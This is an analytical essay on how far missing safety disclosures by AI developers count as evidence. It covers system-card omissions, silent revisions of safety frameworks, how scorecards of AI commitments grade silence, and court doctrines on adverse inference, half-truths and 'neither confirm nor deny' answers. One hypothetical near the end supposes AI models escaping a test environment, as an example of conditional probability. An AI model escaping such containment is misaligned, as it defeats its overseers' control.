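In small samples, how often developers leave safety information out varies with the kind of information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that three of seven firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, examined the documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with a system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections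 on child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several others had no public card. The paper cautions that missing documentation does not show that safeguards are missing.

The table applies the limit that Bayes' rule sets on what an omission can prove, which is one divided by the rate of omission.

| Missing item | Share without it | Largest possible increase in the probability that the developer skipped the work |
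|---|---|---|
| Safety result for a specific model, Chinese developers (SemiAnalysis) | 826 of 857 releases | 1.04 times |
| Internal safety results for an agent (Staufer and colleagues) | 25 of 30 agents | 1.2 times |
| Information on outside testing of an agent (Staufer and colleagues) | 23 of 30 agents | 1.3 times |
| Substantive testing for dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute) | 4 of 7 firms | 1.75 times |
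| Adequate disclosure of overlap between training data and tests (Wan and colleagues) | 13 of 13 companies | None |

These limits are misleading for a developer with a known record. In 2025, OpenAI was one of three firms out of seven that reported dangerous capability tests. If it published a system card with no such tests, it would be wrong to dismiss the omission on the grounds that the other four firms had reported none.

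### A developer's own past practice

It is often better to compare a developer's latest document with its own earlier ones. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from tests later used to evaluate it, which can inflate its scores.

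Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, so a reader who compared the three companies' latest cards would have thought Anthropic unusually open on the subject. The reader would have noticed that something was missing only by comparing Anthropic's latest card with its earlier ones.

The strength of a missing figure as evidence can depend on whether it is compared with the industry's record or the developer's own. In an invented example, 10% of system cards across the industry report a particular contamination figure, and a developer's last four cards all included it but its fifth does not. At the industry rate, a developer that still measures contamination would omit the figure 90% of the time, and one that has stopped measuring it would always omit it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1. The developer's own record can be used instead by applying Laplace's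 rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples. If the developer carries on as before, the rule gives a five in six chance that the fifth card will contain the figure. The chance of omission is then one in six, and the likelihood ratio rises to 6.

That ratio is evidence that the developer changed something, but it does not show what. The developer may, for example, have shortened the card or replaced the test the figure applied to. An accidental omission is less likely when a developer drops an established item, because staff often start from the previous card and someone would have had to remove the item. Simula's finding is therefore a good reason to ask Anthropic what changed, but not evidence that it stopped checking for contamination.

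AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 it published figures for the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but Wan and colleagues found that it no longer did so in 2025. AI21 could hardly argue that such figures are impossible to produce, although it might have had new commercial reasons to keep them private. Its overall transparency score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company can become more open in general while withdrawing particular items.

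Judging developers by their own records only reveals when they stop disclosing something, so a company that has never reported on contamination would pass every year. Readers who used no other comparison would criticise Anthropic for dropping a few details but would not criticise companies that had always disclosed less. They would also give developers a reason not to publish anything they might later want to withdraw.

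Developers could make discontinued disclosures easier to find by listing them, but their changelogs usually have a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a changelog, added two days after publication, that includes changes as small as a switch to American spelling. But it covers only edits to that card, so finding differences from the previous model's card requires a comparison like Simula's.

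Safety frameworks are easier to compare, since each new version replaces an older one. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He then checked whether a reader could have learned of each material change from the developer's own account of the revision. The accounts did not mention 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the general subject, but not what had changed or in which direction.

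Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If vague mentions count as silence, developers were silent about 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. The likelihood ratio is about 1.35, so an unannounced change is slightly more likely than an announced one to be a weakening. The ratio for unpublished antidepressant trials is far higher, at about 23. Part of the gap between weakenings and strengthenings could come from developers listing the changes they were proud of and forgetting the rest. The figures are also provisional, because a Claude model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked the codes by hand.

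Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has made revisions easy to compare by publishing a marked-up copy of each one that shows every change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name. Anthropic lists the changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework across four versions, but the list is hard to check because the company has withdrawn the first three versions from the site where it published them.

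## How scorecards of AI commitments treat missing evidence

Unlike researchers who count omissions, people who compile scorecards usually have to decide whether a company behaved well. A scorecard grades several developers against a fixed list of criteria, and the graders have to enter something for each criterion even when a company has published nothing about it. The right entry in that case depends on what they want to measure.

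Some scorecards measure disclosure itself, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose methods other graders have borrowed. A company that has published nothing about its training data gets no point for disclosing it, and that score is correct however carefully the company handles the data. Other scorecards use disclosure as a stand-in for conduct. Graders may want to know whether a company protects its models from theft, but they can only check whether it has publicly described its protections. A zero may be wrong in this case, because a company can protect its models well without telling anyone how.

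When evidence for a commitment is missing, graders can score the commitment as zero, leave it out of the calculation, give partial credit, or ask the company before deciding. Their choice can change a company's score by ten percentage points or more.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The most detailed scorecard of the White House commitments mostly counts missing evidence as a zero. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the commitments' text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. A zero could mean that they found no relevant document or that the documents they found didn't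 prove enough.

Companies often needed specific evidence to earn a point. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming, because it didn't show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Microsoft published safety test results for its Phi-4 model but got no point for reporting safety evaluations, because the results didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A reader who saw only the zeros might think neither company had done any safety testing.

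The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. They collected each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for more evidence on each indicator. In all, they reviewed hundreds of documents. They acknowledge they will have missed some documents, because companies take old ones down or bury them deep in their websites.

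Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each awarded 53% of the points at random would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement rate was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On average, the two researchers initially disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators, so small differences in the final ranking, such as Anthropic's one-point lead over Google, mean little.

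The average score was 53%, and the median was 50%. (The abstract of the conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper gives the average as 54%, but the individual scores average 53.3%.) OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%.

### What a zero means in that study

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their method, which is that companies may "satisfy their voluntary commitments but do not provide any public evidence of implementation". Only seven of the 30 indicators come from the sixth commitment's promise to publish reports.

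For those seven, a zero is fairly direct evidence of a broken promise, since the company promised to publish something and the researchers couldn't find it. The average score on them was 64%. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the July 2023 text covers only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model well behind that frontier, so Microsoft may not have owed a public report on it.

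For the other 23 indicators, the companies promised to do something, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that they had done it. One of these indicators is sharing information about risks with governments. Companies earned the point only if the information they shared was not already public, so they had to reveal publicly that they were sharing something in private. OpenAI and Anthropic did so through agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A company that warned an official in confidence and told nobody else would have scored zero.

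The study can also credit companies too generously. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. It wasn't clear whether members shared information about risks there, so the researchers made that a separate indicator, which only seven companies met.

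These choices make it hard to explain why, in the study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership was generally enough to earn two of the 30 points, which accounts for about seven percentage points of the gap. The members may also take their commitments more seriously. But they include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to employ people to write policies, model cards and progress reports, and the scores don't distinguish better conduct from better documentation.

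### Security measures that companies may prefer to keep secret

The difference between silence and inaction matters most for model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues made each promise an indicator, and report in their abstract that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three.

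The abstract gives the average score for this commitment as 17%, but the results section gives it as 22.9%. The detailed tables show that the difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company. The 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned a total of eight, and 8 out of 48 is 17%. In the tables, the researchers also gave Palantir all three of its points by default, because as far as they knew it didn't develop frontier models, and 11 out of 48 is 22.9%.

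The count of 11 companies with zero includes Palantir, so it is consistent only with the lower average, but the results section reports it with the higher one. With Palantir's default points, ten companies scored zero. Palantir's overall score also appears as both 37% and 47%, a difference of three points out of 30. Leaving Palantir out of the calculation for this commitment would give 8 out of 45, or 18%.

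On any of these calculations, most companies disclosed very little about how they protect their weights, but this is weak evidence that they don't protect them. Of the 15 companies other than Palantir, only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. Because the other 14 were all silent, Bayes' rule implies that a company's silence can multiply the probability that it had no programme by at most 15/14, or about 1.07. Amazon got a zero because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models, but it would be surprising if one of the world's largest cloud providers made no effort to detect insider threats.

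A company can also have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so other companies could probably disclose more without harming themselves. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats just for indicating in its Responsible Scaling Policy that a programme existed. A thief would learn almost nothing from that, so security is a poor reason for disclosing nothing.

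The point is also limited evidence of a programme's quality, because a company could earn it with one sentence about a weak programme or miss it by not mentioning an excellent one. Inflection, for example, described restricting access to its data and code but got no point for restricting access to weights because it didn't mention weights specifically.

### Full marks for promises that did not apply

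The same graders can treat a gap very differently when they know the reason for it, as they did with the commitment on watermarking. Companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example by embedding a hidden mark in them. The average score on this commitment's four indicators was 92%, by far the highest for any commitment. Eight of the 16 companies had no audio or image models among those assessed, and Wang and colleagues gave them all full marks.

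Zeros would have been unfair, because these companies hadn't broken the promise. But giving them full marks by default raised their overall scores for something they had never had to do. Nvidia scored 15 out of 30, or 50%, including four default points for watermarking. Without the watermarking indicators, it would have scored 11 out of 26, or 42%. Half of Palantir's 14 points were default points, four for watermarking and three for security.

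The table shows how four rules would change the scores of Meta, which got no points for the three security indicators, and Palantir, which got seven points for indicators that didn't apply to it.

| Rule for the uncertain indicators | Meta (3 indicators) | Palantir (7 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 20 of 30 (67%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Give half credit | 21.5 of 30 (72%) | 10.5 of 30 (35%) |
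| Leave them out | 20 of 27 (74%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Give full credit | 23 of 30 (77%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

In their detailed tables, the researchers in effect used the first row for Meta and the last for Palantir, which put Meta 20 percentage points ahead. If they had left out the uncertain indicators for both companies, Meta would have been 44 points ahead.

Meta's 74% also depends on an assumption, because leaving out an indicator has the same effect on the percentage as assuming that the company meets it at the same rate as the others. Meta met 74% of the other indicators, but that is weak evidence of how well it guards its weights. Graders who leave out an indicator for Meta would also have to do so for other companies. Microsoft also lacked one security point, and leaving that out would raise its score from 73% to 76%, above Meta's.

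Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but hadn't shown that it was doing so. It had also let the public download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers scored it. Those weights no longer needed protection from theft, though Meta still had a duty to protect any weights it hadn't released. The researchers could reasonably have treated the indicators as failed, unknown or partly inapplicable.

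The rule matters even more for the industry as a whole. The companies got 184 zeros on the 23 indicators for which they had made no promise to publish. If they had privately met all of those indicators, their average score would have been 92% instead of 53%. The 92% figure is far too generous, because in many cases the researchers had found a document describing something that fell short. But the study can't show where between the two figures the companies' real conduct lies. It shows much more reliably that the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised from published documents.

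### Grading the promise to publish a safety framework

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, uses its Seoul Tracker to grade signatories on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. If a signatory published nothing by the deadline, a grader can give it a failing grade for publication without guessing what it did in private.

A grader needs to check which companies made the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that four of nine companies had no published framework. Two of them, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments, so they had missed the deadline by more than a year. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, hadn't signed. But the institute's reviewers were grading the quality of safety practices, and their grades for safety frameworks don't separate signatories from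 non-signatories. They gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. Anyone using these grades to judge whether companies kept their word would treat the two that broke the promise the same as the two that never made it.

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates the content of companies' published frameworks. Its criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible for managing them. The Future of Life Institute borrowed this structure and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but used its own reviewers to do the grading.

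Ratings of this kind are useful for comparing companies' commitments, but less so for comparing what companies do. A company might have a careful procedure for stopping a dangerous release but leave it out of its framework, so someone rating the document can't give credit for it. Another company might describe an excellent procedure that its managers ignore. Still, a missing procedure is a defect if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to it, because nobody can hold a company to a rule it hasn't published.

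### Expert judgement in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement, whereas Wang and colleagues used fixed criteria. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

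The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or is just poor at disclosing them. It tried to choose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, so it left out how well they protect their model weights, which they rarely disclose. A company that never mentions its weight security loses several points in the White House study and none in the index. Leaving the subject out avoids penalizing companies for prudent secrecy, but a company with terrible security can then get the same grade as one with excellent security, and the index gives neither a reason to disclose more.

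The experts sometimes disagreed about how to treat gaps within the areas they did grade. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted no reports that these companies had retaliated against whistleblowers. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, because employees without a safe way to complain may keep quiet. All three companies got an F for governance. Alibaba got a D-, although the institute cites a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. The experts may have credited Alibaba for other things, but the result shows that a company with almost no record can get a lower grade than one with documented misconduct.

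The index benefits from using evidence that companies don't control, including news reports and independent tests of their models. This makes it easier to find differences between policy and practice. For example, the experts concluded that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. It also means that some low grades can't be explained by missing disclosures. xAI got an F for current harms after experts cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexualised images of children. Mistral also got an F in that area, where the institute reported that its models did much worse than most on safety tests.

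The institute also records the reasons for some gaps. For example, it lists Meta as having "declined to sign" the EU Code of Practice and the three Chinese companies as having "no public stance" on it. For reports submitted to a G7 transparency scheme, it notes that the Chinese companies are not based in G7 countries. Readers can therefore distinguish between companies that refused, companies that said nothing, and companies that had no particular reason to take part. Each expert decides how much these notes affect the grade.

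### Companies that did not answer the survey

Graders can resolve some unexplained gaps by asking companies about them. Wang and colleagues describe how Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in 2024 how they had met each one. All but Inflection replied. Her conclusions were broadly similar to those Wang and colleagues later reached from public documents. This is some evidence that public documents aren't hopelessly misleading, although she also relied largely on the companies' own accounts.

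The Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies on its scorecard on 20 April 2026. The survey covered matters that companies often don't publish, such as whistleblowing policies, relationships with outside evaluators and how they test models before staff use them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Five of eight companies had answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

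Failing to answer can lower a company's grade directly, because taking part in the survey is one of ten indicators for information sharing. The institute doesn't publish the experts' individual grades, so outsiders can't calculate the effect, but it was probably small. If an expert weighted all ten indicators equally, the survey would count for one sixtieth of the overall grade. Moving from the worst mark to the best on that indicator would add about 0.07 to an overall score that runs from 0 to 4.3. Mistral's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, which would still be the lowest.

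The actual grades also suggest that not answering the survey has a small effect. Z.ai answered it and got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba and xAI, which didn't. Overall, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87.

The indirect effect may be larger. Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published whistleblowing policies, but the experts credited them for details they gave the institute through the survey or for related material they had published. A company that didn't answer couldn't get credit for anything it had kept private, but it also avoided revealing its weaknesses. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its staff's use of new models, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. It made no similar recommendation to the others, although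 they hadn't shown that they did any better. OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment, so the disclosure doesn't seem to have lowered its score much.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall grades. Companies with more to boast about may be more willing to answer, and larger safety teams have more time to fill in questionnaires, so this overlap doesn't show that answering raised their grades or that silence is a sign of poor safety.

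xAI's silence is the most informative of the four, because it had answered the previous survey. That is a reason to ask xAI what changed, but not evidence that it stopped testing its models.

Mistral was in the index for the first time, so it had no such record. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral said the index's framework wasn't suited to its approach, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report published by eNCA. Mistral develops open models, which anyone can download and modify.

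The objection is partly valid for a few indicators. For example, the Future of Life Institute assesses whether companies stop users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder when users have their own copy. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey, where it could have said which questions didn't apply.

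A company's answers to a survey don't prove what it does. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It lists Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented" on the basis of Anthropic's own answer. Surveys still give outsiders claims they can quote and later check, on some questions where they previously had no information.

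### Whether silence should score zero

The best reason to score silence as zero is that it gives companies an incentive to disclose. Suppose Meta had lacked all three security measures and admitted it. It would have scored 67% whether graders counted unknown indicators as zero or left them out, because an admitted failure isn't missing data. If graders left unknown indicators out, Meta could have scored 74% by saying nothing, so that rule rewards companies for hiding their failures. Scoring silence as zero removes that reward and lets a company gain a point by publishing evidence of something it already does.

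The zero rule also puts the burden of providing evidence on the party that has it. A company knows whether it has a programme to detect insider threats and can say so in a sentence, while an outsider might search for weeks and still not know. The White House signatories received public credit for their public promises, so it seems fair to expect them to show what they did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments. They praise Anthropic's page listing its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, but they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic met those commitments.

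Scoring missing evidence as zero makes the score a poor guide to conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing gets the same score as one that leaves them unguarded. The rule also rewards companies for writing about safety, which is much easier than improving it. If investors and regulators start to rely on the scores, companies will have more reason to produce documents that match the criteria. A company that admits a failure also scores no better than one that conceals it. Graders could fix this by giving partial credit for an admission, but they would then be measuring honesty as well as safety.

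The rule is easiest to defend when the company promised to publish the missing item, because failing to publish it breaks the promise being graded. For other promises, graders could publish one score for what a company has shown and a range for what it may have done. This would keep most of the incentive to disclose without graders claiming to know what happened in private. Meta would get a zero for disclosure on the three security indicators, and its overall score for conduct would be between 67% and 77%. It could narrow that range by publishing a few sentences about its security.

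Readers can make this correction if the graders publish enough detail. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with a reason for each, so the effect of Palantir's three points is visible. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers but keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can see which companies stayed silent but not how much each expert marked them down for it.

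## What courts and regulators infer from unanswered questions

A low grade on a scorecard hurts a silent company's reputation somewhat, but a party that stays silent in a court or a government investigation can lose money or liberty. Judges and legislators have therefore set rules for when a decision-maker may hold silence against someone. The usual rule is the adverse inference, which lets a decision-maker assume that withheld information was unfavourable to the party withholding it. American courts have drawn such inferences since the nineteenth century, but only under conditions that most outsiders' questions to AI developers don't meet.

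### A witness who stays away

In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the classic version of the rule and then refused to apply it. Prosecutors had accused Graves of murdering a man in Indian Territory. Witnesses had seen two men travelling together, one with a wife and two small children, and identified Graves as the man who survived. Graves claimed he was at least 100 miles away in Arkansas. His wife was in town during the trial but stayed out of the courtroom. The prosecutor told the jury that she should have been sitting beside her husband, where the witnesses could see whether she was the woman they remembered. The jury convicted him.

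The Court accepted that if a party "has it peculiarly within his power to produce witnesses" who could clear up the matter, and doesn't produce them, the presumption is that their testimony would have hurt him. But the law at the time barred a wife from testifying for or against her husband, so Graves had no duty to bring his wife to court merely so that others could look at her. The Court ordered a new trial.

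Justice Brewer dissented. He thought the wife was evidence even if she couldn't testify, as a knife with a recognisable mark would have been. He conceded that she might have been ill or estranged from her husband, but saw no reason for jurors to ignore her absence. He had a point about probability, since a guilty man would have had more reason than an innocent one to keep her out of sight. The majority decided what a prosecutor may ask a jury to infer, not whether her absence was informative. Similarly, a developer's silence can be weak evidence of a problem even if no court would allow an inference from it.

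The rule also requires that the party have special control over the evidence. In *De Gregorio v. United States*, a criminal case from the 1920s, the prosecution called only one of the two police officers involved. The appeals court held that the jury need not infer anything from the other's absence, because the rule doesn't apply to a witness who would only repeat what others had said and was no better placed to know the facts. If a developer publishes its own biological test results but not an outside evaluator's report on the same tests, the missing report may be redundant too. It would matter more if the evaluator had run tests that nobody else had.

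### Weak evidence in place of strong

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) contains a much stronger statement about silence. In July 1934 the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas and New Mexico wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight at the top of the letter. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from later showing the best films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. Most of the independent cinemas described at the trial charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed the restrictions in four Texas cities with only minor exceptions, and all rejected a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

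The government suspected that the distributors had made an illegal agreement with one another, but had no direct evidence of it. The distributors called their local managers as witnesses, who testified that they had acted independently. But these managers had no authority to accept the restrictions, and no distributor called the senior officials who had negotiated them.

The Court reasoned that if a party produces weak evidence when it has strong evidence available, the strong evidence must have been unfavourable. "Silence then becomes evidence of the most convincing character," it concluded. However, the Court had already found that the distributors' motive, the shared letter and their matching responses justified inferring an agreement, and it wrote that the missing testimony "supported and strengthened" that inference. It also held that the distributors had broken the law even without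 an agreement among themselves, because each had knowingly joined the scheme, so the result didn't depend on their silence.

An AI developer accused of skipping an assessment could repeat the distributors' mistake by offering a press officer's assurance instead of a dated summary from the team that ran the tests. Choosing the weaker evidence is suspicious only if the developer was free to release the summary.

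The same court had set a limit on such reasoning in *Mammoth Oil Co. v. United States* (1927). The government had presented enough evidence to show that the company obtained an oil lease through fraud, and its main representative in the deal didn't testify. The U.S. Supreme Court gave his silence considerable weight against the company, but warned that silence couldn't establish a fact that the other evidence didn't reasonably support.

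### Silence after a warning

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) concerned a Rhode Island prisoner whom officers accused of inciting a disturbance. Officials told Palmigiano the charge and the main evidence the day before his disciplinary hearing. They also told him that the state might prosecute him, and that he could stay silent but they would hold it against him. He said nothing, and the disciplinary board put him in segregation for 30 days.

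The Court allowed the board to consider his silence, largely because silence alone could not convict him. Rhode Island required substantial evidence in the record, and the board had written reports from prison officers. The Court distinguished earlier cases in which states had dismissed employees or cancelled contracts simply because people refused to answer questions. It also kept the rule that prosecutors may not ask a criminal jury to infer guilt from a defendant's failure to testify.

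In a footnote, the Court quoted a test from John Wigmore's treatise on evidence. The test is whether the person would naturally have made the missing statement. Historians use much the same test when they consider whether an ancient author had reason to record an event.

Justice Brennan objected that the board was penalising Palmigiano for using his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. He added that innocent people may stay silent because they fear that an answer will link them to a crime. Palmigiano had particular reason to be careful, since he couldn't have his lawyer at the hearing and prosecutors might later have used his words against him. American corporations don't have this constitutional right, but a developer that expects a lawsuit may have a similar practical reason for silence, even if it ran every test it promised.

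### Adverse facts available

American trade law goes further in penalising silence. When American producers complain that a foreign company is dumping goods (selling them in the United States for less than their normal value), the Department of Commerce sends the company a detailed questionnaire about its prices and costs. The department usually can't force a company abroad to answer, so section 776 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets it fill the gap with "facts otherwise available". If the company has not cooperated to the best of its ability, the department may choose facts unfavourable to the company, a practice known as adverse facts available.

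Suppose American steelmakers accuse a foreign mill of selling at 60% below normal value, while the department finds a margin of 12% for a rival mill that answers its questions. If the accused mill ignores the questionnaire, the department may be able to use the 60% figure to set the mill's duty. Before using figures from a complaint, the department must check them against independent sources as far as practicable. If a company replies but leaves gaps, the department must normally point them out and, where practicable, give the company a chance to fill them.

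In *Nippon Steel Corp. v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the department can apply this rule without showing that a company withheld information on purpose. A company has to make its best effort, so forgetfulness is a poor excuse and careless record-keeping falls short.

The mill's 60% duty would not be an estimate of how much dumping took place. In 2015, Congress explicitly told the department that it need not work out what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated. The duty is partly meant to leave a company worse off for refusing than for answering, as with scorecards that score silence as zero. If a developer withheld its biological test results, an AI regulator with the same power could treat the model as having reached the highest risk level that other evidence supported, and require safeguards to match. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act expressly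 provides for this.

### The conditions these rules share

No single ruling imposes every condition, but four recur:

- The silent party had a duty to answer, or a strong reason to.
- It controlled the information.
- It knew that silence could count against it.
- Other evidence pointed the same way.

Bayes' rule explains these conditions, since duty, control and notice all make silence less common among parties with nothing to hide. Suppose that 60% of compliant developers and 90% of noncompliant ones would ignore a casual question, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for noncompliance. A regulator then asks the same question with a deadline and the threat of a fine, and only 10% of compliant developers and 60% of noncompliant ones fail to answer. The ratio rises to 6, even though more noncompliant developers now reply.

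Other evidence matters because it raises the prior probability. With a likelihood ratio of 6, silence raises a 5% suspicion to only 24%, well short of the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts normally apply. It raises a 50% suspicion to 86%. A rule that silence can't decide a case alone therefore protects parties when there is little other evidence against them.

### Omissions and half-truths

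Silence may also be illegal, whatever it suggests about the facts. American securities law treats a company that says nothing about a subject differently from one that gives an incomplete account of it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations body adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining. Macquarie's share price fell about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements and the omission of important facts needed to keep a company's statements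 from misleading. Moab argued that Macquarie had a separate legal duty to disclose known trends likely to affect its business.

The Court held unanimously that a pure omission can't support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another regulation required the disclosure, though a half-truth can. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake (a pure omission) with one who tells them he had dessert (a half-truth). Its simplest example of a pure omission is a company that fails to file a required report at all. An investor may therefore have a better fraud claim against a company that files a misleading report than against one that files nothing.

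That doesn't make the missing report lawful. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and a different statute makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the documents they file when offering securities for sale. In *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Moab's claims based on pure omissions but revived those based on half-truths.

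Moab argued that investors know companies must disclose such trends, so they will take silence to mean there are none. The Court rejected the argument because the rule covers only "statements made", and it didn't decide whether investors would be wrong to draw that conclusion. Readers of system cards make a similar inference when they expect a section and don't find it.

System cards can contain both kinds of silence. Suppose a developer's safety framework covers biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but the developer tested its latest model only for the first two. One version of the card reports those results and doesn't mention loss of control. Another reports the same results and adds, "We evaluated the model under our safety framework and found that it did not reach any of our risk thresholds." A reader of the second card would reasonably think the developer had checked all three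 risks.

The second card is a half-truth, and the first is closer to a pure omission. The line between them can be unclear, because a title such as "Results of our framework evaluations" might imply complete coverage even if every sentence is true. The developer could avoid the problem by writing that it had not tested for loss of control. If it had tested and was withholding the result, it could mark the redaction, as SB 53 generally requires.

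A system card is not a securities filing, and an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to show that the missing fact was important to investors and that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. But SB 53 similarly has separate rules for failing to publish and for making misleading statements. Critics can usually make a stronger case against a half-truth than against silence, because they can quote a sentence and show what it left out.

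### "Neither confirm nor deny"

In the United States, a refusal to say whether there is anything to disclose is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the agency for records of its attempts to keep the story out of the press, it replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might need to answer this way, but required it to justify the refusal publicly in as much detail as it could.

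A refusal to comment protects a secret only if the party also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose that journalists ask 100 companies whether one of their models has escaped a test environment, and that 20 have had such an incident. If all 100 refuse to comment, the chance that any one of them had an incident stays at 20%. If 40 of the 80 unaffected companies say "no" and the rest still refuse, the chance for a company that refuses rises to 33%. If 72 say "no", it rises to 71%. Each honest denial makes the remaining refusals more suspicious, so Irregular had reason to refuse all such questions about its clients.

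Official statements can also undermine a refusal to answer. The CIA declined to say whether it had records about drone strikes. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), an appeals court rejected that response because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

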